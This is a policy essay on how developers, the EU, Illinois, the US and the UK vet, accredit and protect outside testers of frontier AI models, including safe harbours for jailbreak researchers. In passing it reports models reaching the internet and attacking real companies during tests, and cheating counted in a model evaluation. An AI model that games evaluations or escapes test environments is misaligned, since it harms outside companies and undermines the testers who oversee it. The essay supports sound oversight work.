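
Contracts set most of the rules for outside testers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers typically negotiate a separate contract for each engagement, the public rarely sees the terms, and developers have substantial influence over timing, scope and publication. Hurel and colleagues found that access decisions were ad hoc and security expectations were inconsistent. The same tester may therefore face a stricter review at one company than at another.

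Developers can also send a tester a security questionnaire, as many companies do with their suppliers. The accuracy of the answers depends on the tester's honesty and how well it knows its own weaknesses. METR could truthfully have said in March 2026 that it monitored its use of models, yet it took weeks to notice that a thief was using its key.

Reputation helps in a small field, but only once failures become known. Irregular's environments let models onto the internet for months before any of its customers found out.

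Some shared rules are emerging. Charnock and colleagues cite AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for testers to assess what they are examining. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme vets security researchers and gives those it approves more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues point out that the scheme covers only cybersecurity.

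### What a SOC 2 report covers

The certificate testers are most likely to show a developer is a SOC 2 report, which describes how a company protects the data it handles for others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the company against them. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing. The company also decides which systems the report covers, so a tester could leave out the machines where it runs AI agents.

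A Type I report, like METR's, covers only the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

Suppose a large tester promises to close departing employees' accounts within 24 hours. For Type I, the auditor checks that the tester has a suitable procedure for doing this. For Type II, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left during the year and look up when their accounts closed. If the tester was late for 5% of leavers, the chance of finding at least one late closure is:

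1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

Type II is better evidence, and a developer has good reason to ask METR to obtain one. Neither type covers how well a tester finds flaws in models or whether it is independent of the developer.

### Four sets of rules

Governments have begun to create demand for outside testing but have not set up a way to approve the testers. The main rules differ in who may test, what access testers get and who is responsible for a leak.

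| Rule | Who may test | Access | Who answers for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified evaluators who don't depend on the developer | Adequate access, information, computing power and time | The developer reports serious breaches to the EU's AI Office; the tester answers to the developer under their contract |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office, or independent experts the Commission appoints | An API or other technical means, including source code | Officials and experts, who have a legal duty of confidentiality |
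| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The auditor, under its confidentiality agreement with the developer |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The federal government | Up to 30 days' early access, if the developer volunteers | The government, under terms agreed with the developer |

### The EU's Code of Practice

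The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but those that don't sign must show it another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits developers of the most advanced models to having independent outsiders evaluate those models. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience of testing models, and "appropriate" information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code doesn't require a particular certificate. Developers also have to run background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased model weights.

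Under the Code, an evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A vendor that earns most of its income from one developer would presumably not meet this requirement, but the Code sets no threshold. It also doesn't specify whether free use of models makes a nonprofit such as METR financially dependent.

Developers must give testers the access appropriate to the test, which can include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 working days suitable for most tests. Its rule on logging, which is disputed, favours testers, because developers may not store or analyse test prompts and answers without the evaluator's express permission. This protects the test questions but removes one defence against someone using a stolen access key.

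Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk, and must have no known feature that would make it more dangerous. This could exempt a cheaper version of an existing model, but probably not a flagship that is much more capable than its predecessor. The developer makes this judgement itself and justifies it to the AI Office.

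Under the Code, a developer can also go ahead without outside testers if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since nobody accredits evaluators, the developer decides who counts as qualified, so a company that didn't want outside testing could reject every applicant. The European think tank interface had proposed an exception with a four-week search, but it also wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme, which the Code doesn't include.

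If a leak leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, the developer must normally report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if the weights leaked through a tester. The developer therefore has a strong reason to require its testers to report breaches faster than that.

The developer must also tell the AI Office what access and resources the outside evaluators had, or have the evaluators report this directly. The office can then see if a reassuring result came from, say, three days of prompting, but the public may see only a summary.

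### The Commission's own tests

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle it or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators that developers choose. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

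These experts are in a stronger position than any invited tester, because the developer can't drop them for being troublesome. But the Commission is meant to use this power when it has particular doubts about a model, not for routine testing before every release. It will also have to recruit its experts from the same small field that developers recruit from.

### Illinois's annual audits

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

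The auditor assesses the company's compliance. If a developer's published safety framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the developer did so, but doesn't have to test the model itself. A company could comply fully with a framework that sets weak tests.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI safety has no agreed equivalents yet, so the first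 auditors will have considerable discretion.

Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The firm suggests that developers consider companies that already do cybersecurity audits or SOC 2 work and could learn what else they need by 2028.

Illinois lets the developer impose strict security on the auditor, such as banning notes or requiring the auditor to read documents on site. This reduces the risk of a leak but may make it hard for auditors to check their conclusions later. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get a redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The attorney general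 might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit, but the auditor will usually be the only outsider who sees everything.

The law does little about leaks through an auditor. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but theft of the weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, according to Latham & Watkins' summary. Developers might therefore never tell the state about a theft that causes neither, whereas the EU's Code would normally require them to report it within days.

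California's and New York's laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but don't require audits. A developer in either state can therefore largely decide how much outside testing to promise.

### US federal policy

Federal policy is voluntary and focuses on national security. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

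Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, much the same concerns developers have about private testers. It rules out mandatory licensing and gives private testers no role. It also states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency would need another legal basis for a claim.

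The order may build on work that CAISI already does. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. Classified results will be even less visible, so the public may learn only that a model was released, even if the government has learned a great deal about it.

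Congress could change this. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, as a sign that lawmakers outside Illinois are considering independent audits.

### Three proposals for vetting testers

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It chose to certify individuals first. Its roadmap covers a much wider market than frontier testing, with 524 companies whose services range from bias checks to governance reviews.

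Its reasons for delaying the other two are persuasive when applied to methods. Certifying a process could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. It can also be slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, took six months to a year on average, according to a survey the roadmap cites, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. Accrediting firms would be difficult because their services vary so much and few suitable standards exist.

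The UK has made gradual progress in developing the AI assurance profession. In June 2026, the government launched a group to develop it in partnership with BCS, the British professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the group's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need. A certification scheme will come later, probably starting with auditors.

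Certifying individuals would have done little to prevent the failures at METR and Irregular, because highly qualified people can work in organisations with poor procedures.

*Frontier AI Auditing* focuses on organisations and how much confidence their findings deserve. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate the audit as a whole, whereas Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels describe only what a tester receives. At the first level, which matches best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine the whole company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

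The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. No current arrangement comes close, including embedded evaluation, because evaluators still depend on the company to show them the right systems and records.

A high level doesn't prove that the auditor is competent, so the paper also proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A small group could then qualify to test for biological risks without showing that it can audit a data centre. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets.

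This is the most complete of the proposals, and it directly addresses the risk that developers will pick lenient testers. The paper calls for standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. But its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which could all benefit from a scheme that recognised organisations like them. That is a reason to keep existing testers from controlling who gets accredited.

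Hurel and colleagues propose shared rules instead of a new authority, organised in three "pillars". The first is a common language, so that "adequate access" means the same thing to a developer in California and a regulator in Brussels. The second is shared practices for granting, securing and withdrawing access, including plans for responding to a breach. The third is regular revision based on evidence from real engagements, with developers and testers sharing information about incidents.

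Incident sharing could be especially valuable, and it could begin without agreement on anything else. A confidential channel might have spread the lessons of Gemini's break-ins during the weeks when Google kept them private. The proposal's weakness is that nobody could exclude a careless tester or make a developer follow the rules.

### Protecting testers nobody invited

Any approved list leaves out researchers who test public models without an invitation. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects these researchers if they act in good faith and follow certain rules. Without one, a researcher who tries to get weapons instructions from a chatbot may break its terms of use, lose their account and perhaps face a lawsuit.

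Safe harbours make flaws more likely to be found by allowing many more people to look for them. Suppose five approved testers each have an independent 30% chance of finding a particular jailbreak. The chance that at least one finds it is 83%. If 1,000 uninvited researchers each have an independent 0.5% chance, the figure is over 99%. In practice, researchers often try similar attacks, so the advantage would be smaller, but a large and varied group is still likely to find things that a few specialists miss.

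The EU's Code contains a partial safe harbour. After a model's release, signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take legal or technical action, which would presumably include closing an account, against these evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not:

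- intentionally disrupt the service without permission
- intentionally access or use people's private data unlawfully
- intentionally endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the developer's published disclosure procedure

That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days, which is a clearer limit than in the embedded evaluators' published terms, which let OpenAI ask for delays. But developers still select the evaluators, using criteria they must publish, so the Code doesn't protect someone who opens an account without being selected.

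*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours only for people who follow established best practices, and warns against leaving nobody liable for harm. Requiring best practice is sensible, because otherwise a criminal could claim to be doing research. Short, public rules would help, since an amateur is unlikely to know what professional auditors consider best practice.

A developer's promise to a researcher doesn't stop another company from complaining to the police if an AI agent gets into its computers during a test. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. Researchers who test agents therefore need the same isolated environments as professional vendors.

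Safe harbours also can't replace vetting for the most sensitive work. A developer can't give every volunteer access to an unreleased model that lacks safeguards, so it still needs a way to decide whom to trust.

### Should accreditation come now or later?

Moving quickly makes most sense where each developer would otherwise repeat the same checks. If five developers each investigate the same ten testers, they carry out 50 investigations, and a small tester has to answer similar questions five times. One accreditor would need only ten investigations, and could insist on evidence that a single customer might not get. Accreditation would also make it harder for a developer that dislikes a tester's findings to call the tester unqualified.

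Setting standards too quickly could lock in poor methods. A standard written in the spring of 2026 would probably have barely covered models attacking real companies during tests. Anthropic's requirements for testers and AISI's stricter controls came only after the summer's incidents. Testers also have no agreed rule on basic matters such as how to count cheating, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it was counted.

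A demanding accreditation scheme could also reduce the number of testers. If accreditation took a year, a team that formed in early 2027 might not be ready for Illinois's first audits. Developers would then depend even more on a few established testers.

Both objections apply mainly to accrediting methods. An accreditor could start with the rules for storing keys, checking staff, declaring conflicts of interest and reporting breaches, which are much older than frontier AI. It could give new testers provisional status while they work under supervision, and let them choose their own tests. It could measure their skill by planting faults and publishing how many each tester found. This would reward new methods that work instead of requiring old ones.

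From January 2028, Illinois will require developers to use auditors with "demonstrated competence". If no independent body has defined that phrase by then, the companies under audit will be the first to decide what it means.
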